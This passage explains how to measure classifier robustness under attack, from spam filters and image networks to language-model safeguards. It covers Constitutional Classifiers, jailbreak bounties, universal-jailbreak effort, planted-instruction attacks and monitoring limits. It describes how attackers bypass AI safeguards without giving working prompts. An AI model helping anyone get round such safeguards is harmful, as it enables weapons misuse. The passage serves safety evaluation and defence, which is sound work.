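The average accuracies in the table are values of the Robustness Index, which Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) introduced in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* for detectors of phishing addresses and network intrusions. They write that a higher index indicates smoother degradation, but the index measures the height of the accuracy curve, not its smoothness. Classifier A gets the highest possible score up to strength 0.8 and collapses completely at 1.0. Two values of the index are also comparable only if they use the same maximum strength, as the follow-up study, *Beyond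 Gradient-Based Attacks*, points out.

The index is also a quick way to check published results. A robustness curve never rises, so its average can't be higher than its starting point, the clean accuracy. In one of Rajhans and Khawarey's tables, an intrusion detector trained on attacked data has a clean accuracy of 0.73 but a Robustness Index of 0.78 under a one-step attack and 0.92 under PGD. Both indexes are higher than the clean accuracy, so either accuracy rose under attack, which would mean that the attacks were failing, or some of the figures are wrong.

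Some averages leave out accuracy at zero and very low attack strengths. Cairns and colleagues average accuracy over strengths from 0.05 to 0.35, and their main results count only the inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack. Both choices hide a loss of clean accuracy. A defence that misclassified all the difficult inputs even without an attack could still score well, so readers need to see the clean accuracy next to the average.

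The slope at zero is the rate at which accuracy falls under the weakest attacks. It depends only on the inputs closest to the boundary, so it can't show whether accuracy drops sharply under stronger attacks. It is also hard to estimate, because if only 10 of 1,000 test inputs have distances between 0 and 0.05, the slope over that range depends on those 10. Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong have distance zero, so they lower the starting accuracy but do not affect the slope.

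The median distance is the attack strength at which half of the inputs are misclassified. Unlike the mean, it stays finite when a few inputs resist every attack. But B's median would be the same even if its four smallest distances were zero, meaning that B got 40 per cent of clean inputs wrong. Similarly, the strength at which accuracy falls below a chosen floor doesn't show how accuracy changes above or below that floor.

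An evaluator who uses an area has to decide at what attack strength to stop. Risse and colleagues suggest using the data as a guide. They measured the distance between two images as the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distance between images of different classes was 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. No classifier can keep a robust accuracy of 100 per cent once the attack strength reaches half of that distance, which for the traffic signs is 0.035, or about 9/255. Few pairs are that close, so this unavoidable loss is small at first.

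### Several kinds of attack

An owner may not know how attackers will measure cost, or may face several attackers with different methods. Scionis and colleagues computed the Defense Optimality Index for four ways of measuring the size of a change, including ways that a network's training had not prepared it for. These are four of the CIFAR-10 networks, with the index in per cent:

| Trained to resist changes measured by | Number of values changed | Sum of changes | Euclidean length | Largest single change | Lowest | Average |
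|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 | 25.5 | 50.9 |
| Sum of changes | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 65.6 |
| Sum, Euclidean length and largest change | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 57.7 |
| Euclidean length | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 | 62.7 |

The network in the top row ranks first of the 20 on the measure it was trained for but in the bottom half on the other three. The network trained only on Euclidean length has the highest minimum score in the pool, so by that criterion it is a safer choice than the network trained on three measures at once. The networks also differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training measure.

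Averaging scores over attack types suits an owner who can estimate how common each type will be. The Software Engineering Institute suggests weighting the types by importance or likelihood. Comparing classifiers by their lowest score suits an owner who expects attackers to find and use the most effective type. The two rules lead to different choices here, since the network trained on the sum of changes has the highest average of the four but not the highest minimum score.

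Even the lowest score across attack types can be too high, because an attacker may be able to use a different type for each input. The evaluator therefore has to combine the results of all the types for each input, just as with several attacks of one type.

A network's scores on measures it was not trained for give some indication of how well it will withstand unforeseen attacks. Dividing by the frontier makes these scores more informative, because the pool contains networks trained for each measure. A score of 25.5 per cent for the sum of changes therefore means that the network achieves about a quarter of what the pool as a whole achieves. Plain accuracy would not show whether the attack is hard for every network or whether this network is unusually bad at resisting it.

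For a fair test, the evaluator should keep some types of attack secret from the developer until the classifier is finished. The Software Engineering Institute proposes an automated search for manipulations that lower performance the most, which would widen the test but could not cover every possible attack.

### Averaging over a belief about attackers

Suppose the owner can put a probability p(s) on the event that an attacker has strength s. If the attacker uses that strength as damagingly as possible, the owner should expect a performance of

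expected performance = the sum of p(s) × V(s) over all strengths s.

For a continuous range of strengths, an integral replaces the sum. The average accuracy up to a maximum strength S is the special case in which every strength from zero to S is equally likely and greater strengths never occur. Ranking classifiers by area therefore implicitly assumes this distribution. That assumption is odd for most applications, because it makes an attacker who changes almost nothing just as likely as one who makes the largest change allowed.

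The formula also shows what someone must believe about the attackers to prefer one classifier. Suppose the two networks at the start of this comparison face some attackers who can reach only 1/255 and others who can reach 4/255. Training on attacked images gains 5 points against the weaker attackers and loses 11 against the stronger ones. It is the better choice on average only if more than 11 in 16 attackers, about 69 per cent, are weaker. An owner who can't estimate the share precisely may still be confident that it is above or below 69 per cent.

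### Attackers who stop when it no longer pays

Real attackers look at the classifier and decide how much effort to put into each input, whereas the average treats their strength as fixed in advance. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this decision by giving each change a cost and each success a value. The spammer in the model finds the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than the delivered message is worth.

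Suppose a delivered message is worth g to the spammer and each unit of change costs c. The spammer then attacks exactly those messages whose minimal distance is below g/c. Performance falls to the height of the robustness curve at that break-even strength, and the rest of the curve has no effect. With A and B this gives:

| Break-even strength | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 60% |
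| 1.1 | 0% | 50% |

B has the larger area, but A is much better if attackers break even at 0.9. No attack on A would then be profitable, so nobody attacks it and the owner's records contain no sign of danger. If the value of a successful attack then rises by a quarter, every input becomes worth attacking. B's owner sees attacks from the beginning and would notice a rise much sooner.

Attackers differ in what a success is worth to them, so the owner may still need an average. The probabilities used in that average should describe the attackers' break-even strengths, not the strengths of the attacks on record. If the attackers' break-even strength is 0.9, B's records contain attacks of strength 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, because each attacker uses no more strength than necessary. Averaging B's curve over those four strengths gives an accuracy of 75 per cent, but its actual accuracy is 60 per cent.

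Dalvi and colleagues tested their approach on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up evidence from the words much like a points-based filter. A delivered message was worth as much to the spammer as 20 word changes cost. These are the results for one setting of the filter:

| What the spammer may do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
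|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | none given |
| Add words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adversary-aware filter finds the original messages that a spammer would have turned into the one it received, and adds up their probabilities. A message stuffed with innocent words becomes suspicious because a disguised advert would look like that.

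The figure of 93 is not a point on the new filter's robustness curve, because the spammer prepared the messages against the ordinary filter and did not know that it had been replaced. To measure the new filter's robustness, an evaluator would have to let the spammer attack it directly. Dalvi and colleagues partly did this by letting both sides take turns, with the spammer learning an approximate copy of the current filter each time. When the spammer could add words, the filter's performance swung between two levels and never settled. The spammer added innocent words until the filter associated them with spam, then switched to others, and the old words gradually became useful again.

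In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their spammer has one advert that the filter blocks and one legitimate message that it accepts, and can send test messages to see which get through. The spammer starts from the accepted message and undoes its differences from the advert one at a time, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the message still passes. They proved that, for a linear filter in this setting, the final message needs at most twice the minimum number of changes to the advert.

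One study compared two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. At the thresholds used, both filters blocked 10 per cent of legitimate mail, so neither could look more robust simply by blocking more mail.

| | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of words changed | 23 | 10 |
| Largest number of words changed | 723 | 49 |
| Median number of test messages | 261,000 | 119,000 |
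| Attempts that failed at the start | 16.3% | 27.6% |

If a spammer is willing to change at most 15 words to get an advert delivered, fewer than half of the successful attempts against naive Bayes stay within that limit, compared with more than half of those against the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek attribute the difference to the maximum entropy filter having more large weights. The medians exclude attempts that failed at the start, which were more common against the maximum entropy filter, so the gap between the filters may be smaller than it looks. The spammer did not know the filter and needed many test messages, but in the median case the number of word changes was within 17 per cent of the true minimum.

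The spammer pays for the test messages once and can spread that cost over many copies of an advert. Suppose the test messages cost as much as 10,000 word changes, and a delivered copy is worth as much as 20. With 1,000 copies, each copy's share of the cost is 10 word changes, so the spammer profits only by changing fewer than 10 words per copy. With 100,000 copies, the share falls to 0.1 and the limit rises to 19.9. A filter that is expensive to study therefore deters small attackers much more than large ones.

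Other losses and choices also shift the break-even point. In a model by Dritsoula (2017), the attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against the penalty for being detected, and the defender weighs detections against false alarms. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which builds on earlier work by Dalvi and colleagues, gives the example of fraudsters who learn that huge transactions attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. Attack strength per transaction then doesn't measure the total damage. An owner who fears this kind of attack should treat the whole series of transactions as one attack and measure the money stolen per week.

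### When hardening pays

Making a classifier more robust usually costs some clean performance. The Software Engineering Institute gives a simple rule for deciding whether that is worthwhile. Let q be the share of future cases that attackers manipulate. Let the cost be the performance that hardening loses on ordinary cases, and the benefit the performance it gains on manipulated ones. The expected improvement is

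q × benefit − (1 − q) × cost,

which is positive if

benefit > cost × (1 − q)/q.

The break-even value of q, the share of cases that are attacks, is loss/(loss + gain), where loss is the number of points hardening loses on ordinary cases and gain is the number it gains under attack. If hardening loses 2 points and gains 30, it improves the overall score when attacks make up more than 2/32, or 6.25 per cent, of all cases.

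Published results on adversarial training give very different break-even shares. In the table below, the gain is the increase in the Robustness Index, which assumes that all attack strengths up to 0.3 are equally likely. The first row uses Rajhans and Khawarey's results for a one-step attack, and the others use the Square Attack results in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*.

| Classifier and data | Clean accuracy lost | Average gain under attack | Pays if attacks exceed |
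|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, phishing addresses | 2 points | 10 points | 17% |
| Random forest, network traffic | 0.7 points | 15.6 points | 4.3% |
| XGBoost, phishing addresses | 0.1 points | 38.3 points | 0.3% |
| Random forest, phishing addresses | 0.4 points | −4.9 points | never |

In the last row, hardening made the random forest worse both with and without an attack. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* suggests that training against the strongest changes was too aggressive for a classifier that was already moderately robust. A few thousand examples are too few to measure XGBoost's 0.1 points precisely, so XGBoost's break-even share could easily be several times higher.

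The break-even share also depends on the attackers' strength. The random forest for network traffic had almost no accuracy left at strengths 0.167 and above. After hardening, it kept 32 per cent at 0.167 and 7 per cent at 0.3. If attackers reach 0.167, the hardened version is the better choice when attacks exceed about 2 per cent of cases. If they reach 0.3, that threshold rises to about 9 per cent.

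Accuracy may be the wrong measure if some errors do more harm than others. Dalvi and colleagues counted a lost legitimate message as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a missed advert. Suppose the 2 points of accuracy lost to hardening are all legitimate messages and each counts ten times. The weighted loss is then 20 points, and with a benefit of 30 points the break-even share rises from 6.25 to 40 per cent.

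The owner rarely knows q. The Software Engineering Institute suggests repeating the calculation over a range of values or averaging over them. Because the expected improvement is linear in q, its average depends only on the mean of q. If q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, its mean is 10 per cent, and hardening that gains 30 points under attack but loses 2 otherwise improves expected performance by 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2 points.

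The Institute's formula applies the same manipulation to the old classifier and the hardened one. An evaluator who takes this literally and tests the hardened classifier on inputs prepared against the old one will usually overstate the benefit of hardening, so evaluators have to create new attacks for each classifier.

The formula also treats q as fixed, although hardening may drive attackers away. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 per cent of ordinary cases and 40 per cent of attacked ones, and attackers manipulate 10 per cent of cases. Its overall accuracy is 89.5 per cent. Hardening changes the first two figures to 93 and 70 per cent. Most attackers give up, q falls to 1 per cent, and overall accuracy rises to about 92.8 per cent. If the owner now applies the rule with q at 1 per cent, the original classifier appears better, with a predicted accuracy of about 94.5 per cent. But if the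 owner removed the protection, the attackers would come back and accuracy would return to 89.5 per cent. The owner should estimate q separately for each version of the classifier and compare the resulting overall accuracies.

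## Measuring the safeguards of language models

Companies that offer language models to the public often add classifiers as safeguards. An input classifier checks what the user sends and blocks, for example, requests for help with a chemical weapon. An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and cuts the answer off if it becomes harmful. Other classifiers look for planted instructions, which an attacker hides in a web page or email, hoping the model will follow them when it processes the text for a user.

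These classifiers can miss a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, so evaluators have to measure both errors. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines the two by testing whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Part of the index tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques, which gives a baseline but not the worst case.

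### Effort instead of distance

The number of changed words is a poor measure of how far apart two texts are. Adding the single word "not" to "these two medicines are safe to take together" reverses its meaning, while translating the sentence into French changes nearly every word and keeps the meaning. There is no obvious replacement for this measure. Counting changed words worked for spam because the spammer starts with an advert and has to keep it readable, but someone who wants a dangerous answer from a language model has no original text to preserve and can send anything that works.

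Evaluators measure attack strength by the resources used to find a successful attack, in attempts, computation, hours of skilled work or money. Attempts are useful because a developer can count and limit them. Computation suits automated attacks, including those in which another language model writes the attempts. Money can combine computation and labour, but the same attack gets cheaper as computing prices fall.

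With images, evaluators keep the size of a change separate from the effort of finding it. With language models, the effort is itself the measure of an attack's strength. The earlier definition of V(s) then fails if taken literally, because an attacker who already has a text that gets past the safeguard needs only one attempt. Evaluators who report an effort curve therefore have to state how skilled the attackers are and what they know at the start, such as everything public on the day of the test. The curve also goes out of date, because once someone publishes a working method, everyone else needs almost no effort to get past the unchanged safeguard.

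### Why first-try rates are not enough

Suppose two safeguards each fail on 1 per cent of first tries. With the first, every harmful request has a 1 per cent chance of success on each try. With the second, half of the requests never succeed and the rest have a 2 per cent chance on each try. If the tries are independent, the share of requests that succeed at least once in k tries is 1 − 0.99ᵏ for the first safeguard and ½ × (1 − 0.98ᵏ) for the second. The last column of the table adds a third safeguard, which always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the others.

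| Tries per request | Every request has a 1% chance | Half have a 2% chance, half have none | One in 100 always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 1% |

An attack's success rate on the first try isn't enough to show how a safeguard degrades over repeated tries. If that rate averages p across requests and tries are independent, the share of requests that succeed within k tries lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The share reaches the upper limit when all requests are equally likely to succeed on each try.

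For current models, the success rate of single attempts leaves a wide range of possible success rates for repeated attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that tests AI models and runs public contests, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the November 2026 figures are 1.4 per cent for help with chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological ones. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, they are 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. With a single-attempt rate of 1.4 per cent, anywhere from 1.4 to 76 per cent of requests could succeed within 100 independent tries. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lower first-try rates, but these figures alone don't show which model would better resist someone who keeps trying.

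Results from people who kept trying suggest that the chance of success varies widely. Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants, 5.7 million messages and 157,308 breaks, or 2.8 per cent of messages, alongside its newest public contest, held in November 2026. If every message had an independent 2.8 per cent chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet only 26 per cent of participants ever succeeded. Unless most participants sent only a few messages, success must have depended heavily on who was trying, what they tried and which model they attacked. Successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, which would make sense if people reused methods that worked.

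An attacker who learns from failures can also do better than the upper limit for independent tries. To measure the curve for attacks that don't learn, an evaluator can try each request n times and count the successes, c. The chance that k tries picked at random from the n include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 3 out of 100 tries succeed, for example, the estimate for 10 tries is 27 per cent. Averaging over the requests gives one point on the curve. If the attacker does learn, the evaluator has to repeat the whole search from the beginning several times and record when each search first succeeds.

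A model may still be vulnerable to a request that never succeeds in 100 tries. The evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of success per try is below about 3 per cent. If it were 3 per cent, the chance of at least one success in another 100 tries would be 95 per cent.

### Timing people who search for failures

An early experiment at Redwood Research used time as the measure of strength. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to screen the output of a language model that continued short stories. The classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors then tried to write injuries, in any wording, that the classifier would score as safe. Some had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements.

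The researchers trained new classifiers on the failures and compared the first version with the last. These are the average times to find one failure, with 95 per cent intervals:

| | First classifier | Last classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break a classifier, with or without the tool. But the tool cancelled most of that gain, since a contractor with it broke the last classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than the 20 minutes a contractor without it needed to break the first.

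An ordinary test could not detect the improvement. Each of the four versions missed two or three of 2,447 harmful passages that were not written to fool a classifier. All four used a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages.

The average time determines a curve only with an extra assumption. If failures turn up at a constant rate, the share of searches that have found nothing after t minutes is e^(−t/m), where m is the average time. After an hour, about 1 per cent of searches against the first classifier would still have found nothing, and 10 per cent against the last. The rate may change as contractors learn tricks or get tired, so a report should give the individual times as well as the average.

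Ziegler and colleagues took two precautions that other evaluators could copy. In their main comparison, they assigned each contractor to a random classifier each day without revealing which one, so that skill and effort were spread about evenly across the classifiers. Other contractors then checked that each passage described an injury. The results still depend on who was searching. The contractors' successes against the later classifiers were often borderline cases, but the researchers found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves.

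### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes input and output classifiers that Anthropic trained from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses this list to write example requests and answers, which the developers vary by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known attack methods. After every token (a word or part of one), the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold.

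Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. The test used ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, and together they spent an estimated 4,700 hours (90 per cent interval 3,200 to 7,400).

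A program compared each answer with an unguarded model's answer and graded it by how much of the same detail it contained. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail, though nine answered more than six. When the grading required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. At the half-detail threshold, four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so an average over the ten depends on which questions the evaluator chose.

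The test also exposed problems outside the classifiers. One report seemed to answer everything, but only because a software error let the system keep sending text after the output classifier had flagged a problem. The grading was easy to exploit, since a very long answer could score points without being very useful in practice. Evaluators should therefore attack the system as deployed, and experts should read a sample of the supposed successes.

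The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed. Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers that needed less computation, this time for chemical weapons only. On automated attacks that used methods absent from training, the guarded model blocked more than 95 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and running the model took 23.7 per cent more computation. These are good results, but the system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack was the prototype, not this later version.

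### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four designs by having human testers attack each one. The first is the earlier pair of input and output classifiers. The second is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, so it can recognise content that looks harmless out of context. In the third, a small exchange classifier screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a larger one.

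The fourth replaces the small classifier with a probe, which is a linear classifier like the points-based spam filter. Its features are numbers that the language model already computes while writing, so the probe adds almost no computation. When it flags an exchange, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide.

The testers looked for a single method that would work on eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious bypass is one that drew answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The last column shows the amount of computation relative to the earlier pair.

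| Design | Serious bypasses | Test queries | Bypasses per million queries | Share of real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small, then large classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The third design costs less than a fifth as much to run as the exchange classifier, partly because it uses newer models and a more efficient pipeline. The updated large classifier, used alone, cut the cost to a third. Sending it less traffic reduces the cost further. The small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one and passes on 10 per cent of exchanges, so together they cost roughly 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43 times as much per exchange as the large classifier alone. The probe passes on 5.5 per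 cent and adds almost no cost of its own, so using it instead of the small classifier lowers the figure to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.

The evidence for better robustness is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. If the fourth design were as vulnerable as the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious bypasses in 198,000 queries, but there would still have been about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed between tests. The improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. A rate of 0.05 per cent is a large improvement on the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper, but a smaller one on the 0.073 per cent refused by the earlier pair as rebuilt for this test.

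Cunningham and colleagues also recorded how long the bypasses took to find. Four of the 13 against the earlier pair worked on all eight questions and took 27 hours on average to find. One bypass of the exchange classifier also worked on all eight and took 100 hours. Testers found no bypass of the fourth design that worked on all eight in an estimated 1,736 hours, and its only serious bypass took 30 hours to find.

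No participant in the bounty programme found a bypass for all eight questions against the third design. Experts outside the programme did, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### The cost of a general bypass

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems and attacked the safeguards of some of them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested, but the effort needed varied greatly. In two systems released six months apart, finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one. The experts broke the earlier system with a method that was already public, but had to develop a new one for the later system.

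Safeguards vary by topic and provider, so these two systems don't show that safeguards improved everywhere. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), AISI's Xander Davies said that jailbreaks took about five hours for requests about biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. He also said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A time measured on the best-defended topic is therefore a poor guide to the rest, and an evaluator should report each topic separately.

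More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the differences in safeguards mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing them.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measures attack strength in money, estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. When safeguards hold, the test gives only a lower limit on the cost of an attack, because the attack might have succeeded with a larger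 budget.

Bypassing a safeguard can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent on a science test, but when Cunningham and colleagues applied two attack methods, its score fell to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. An attacker who uses either method therefore gets a much less useful model, and this loss is not measured by simply counting bypasses.

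In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system that would account for such differences. As Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it grades a bypass by the capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Software companies already rate security flaws in a similar way. An evaluator could use these grades to draw a separate curve for each severity level, so that many trivial successes don't outweigh a dangerous one.

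### When one success is enough

For a spam filter, a gradual decline is better than a collapse because each extra message that gets through does only a little more harm. But some language models are used in high-stakes settings, where Ziegler and colleagues describe the aim as "avoiding even a single catastrophic failure while in deployment". If one successful attack can cause a disaster, it helps little that the next hundred are harder. On this view, only the effort needed to find the first general bypass matters, especially since other people can copy it.

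The number of attackers makes this objection stronger. Suppose one attacker takes 100 hours on average to find a bypass, and discoveries come at a constant rate. If 1,000 such attackers search independently, the first of them finds a bypass after six minutes on average. Few attackers are as skilled as professional testers, but a widely used model has far more potential attackers than any test has testers.

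One reply is that a single answer is rarely enough to cause a disaster. Sharma and colleagues consider a harmful project in which the attacker needs the model's help at each of many steps. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that the attacker gets a detailed answer at 60 per cent of the steps and partial information at the rest. If partial information is never enough, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. They describe their model of the project as illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak would break that assumption because it works on nearly every step, so they concentrate on preventing universal jailbreaks.

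Layers of defence can make such a bypass harder to find. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their testers' queries, 14 per cent succeeded against a model with only its trained refusals. An input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Layers help most when they fail on different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. But one attack may defeat all the layers, so evaluators can't calculate the combined failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of the individual layers.

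Monitoring can limit how many attempts an attacker makes. Suppose the developer closes an account after 20 blocked attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has an 18 per cent chance of getting through before losing the account, compared with 63 per cent over 100 attempts. The attacker can open more accounts, but doing so takes time or money and may leave a pattern that the developer can detect.

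When a developer closes bypasses quickly, attackers have to repeat the effort of finding one. If attackers take F days to find a new bypass and the developer takes R days to notice and close it, some bypass is open for a share R/(F + R) of the time. If R is two days, that share is 50 per cent when attackers also need two days, but only about 6 per cent when they need 30. A gradual curve helps here if minor breaches come before a general bypass and the developer learns about them. The developer does learn about them in a bounty programme, because testers have a reason to report what they find. A criminal would keep a working method secret, which would make R much longer.

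These replies depend on the developer's control over the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate classifiers, and the developer can't repair copies that have already been downloaded. A company that runs a model on its own computers can repair the safeguards, but it can't take back an answer that an attacker has already received. The objection therefore holds for harm that a single answer could cause, and the most important measure in that case is the effort needed for the first success. For longer projects on a monitored model, evaluators should also measure how far a bypass gets the attacker and how long it keeps working.

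AISI argues that safeguards can delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, though it does not expect them to prevent all misuse. Governments and companies could use this delay, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen other protections. A safeguard that takes 7 hours to break instead of 10 minutes may contribute to the delay. But the hours in a test don't convert directly into months of protection, because one published method of breaking the safeguard can end the protection for everyone.

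A safeguard needs to be more robust when the model behind it is more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The reason, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, was that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". A classifier whose curve stays the same can therefore be good enough for one model and inadequate for the next, because an attacker gains more by bypassing it on the newer model.
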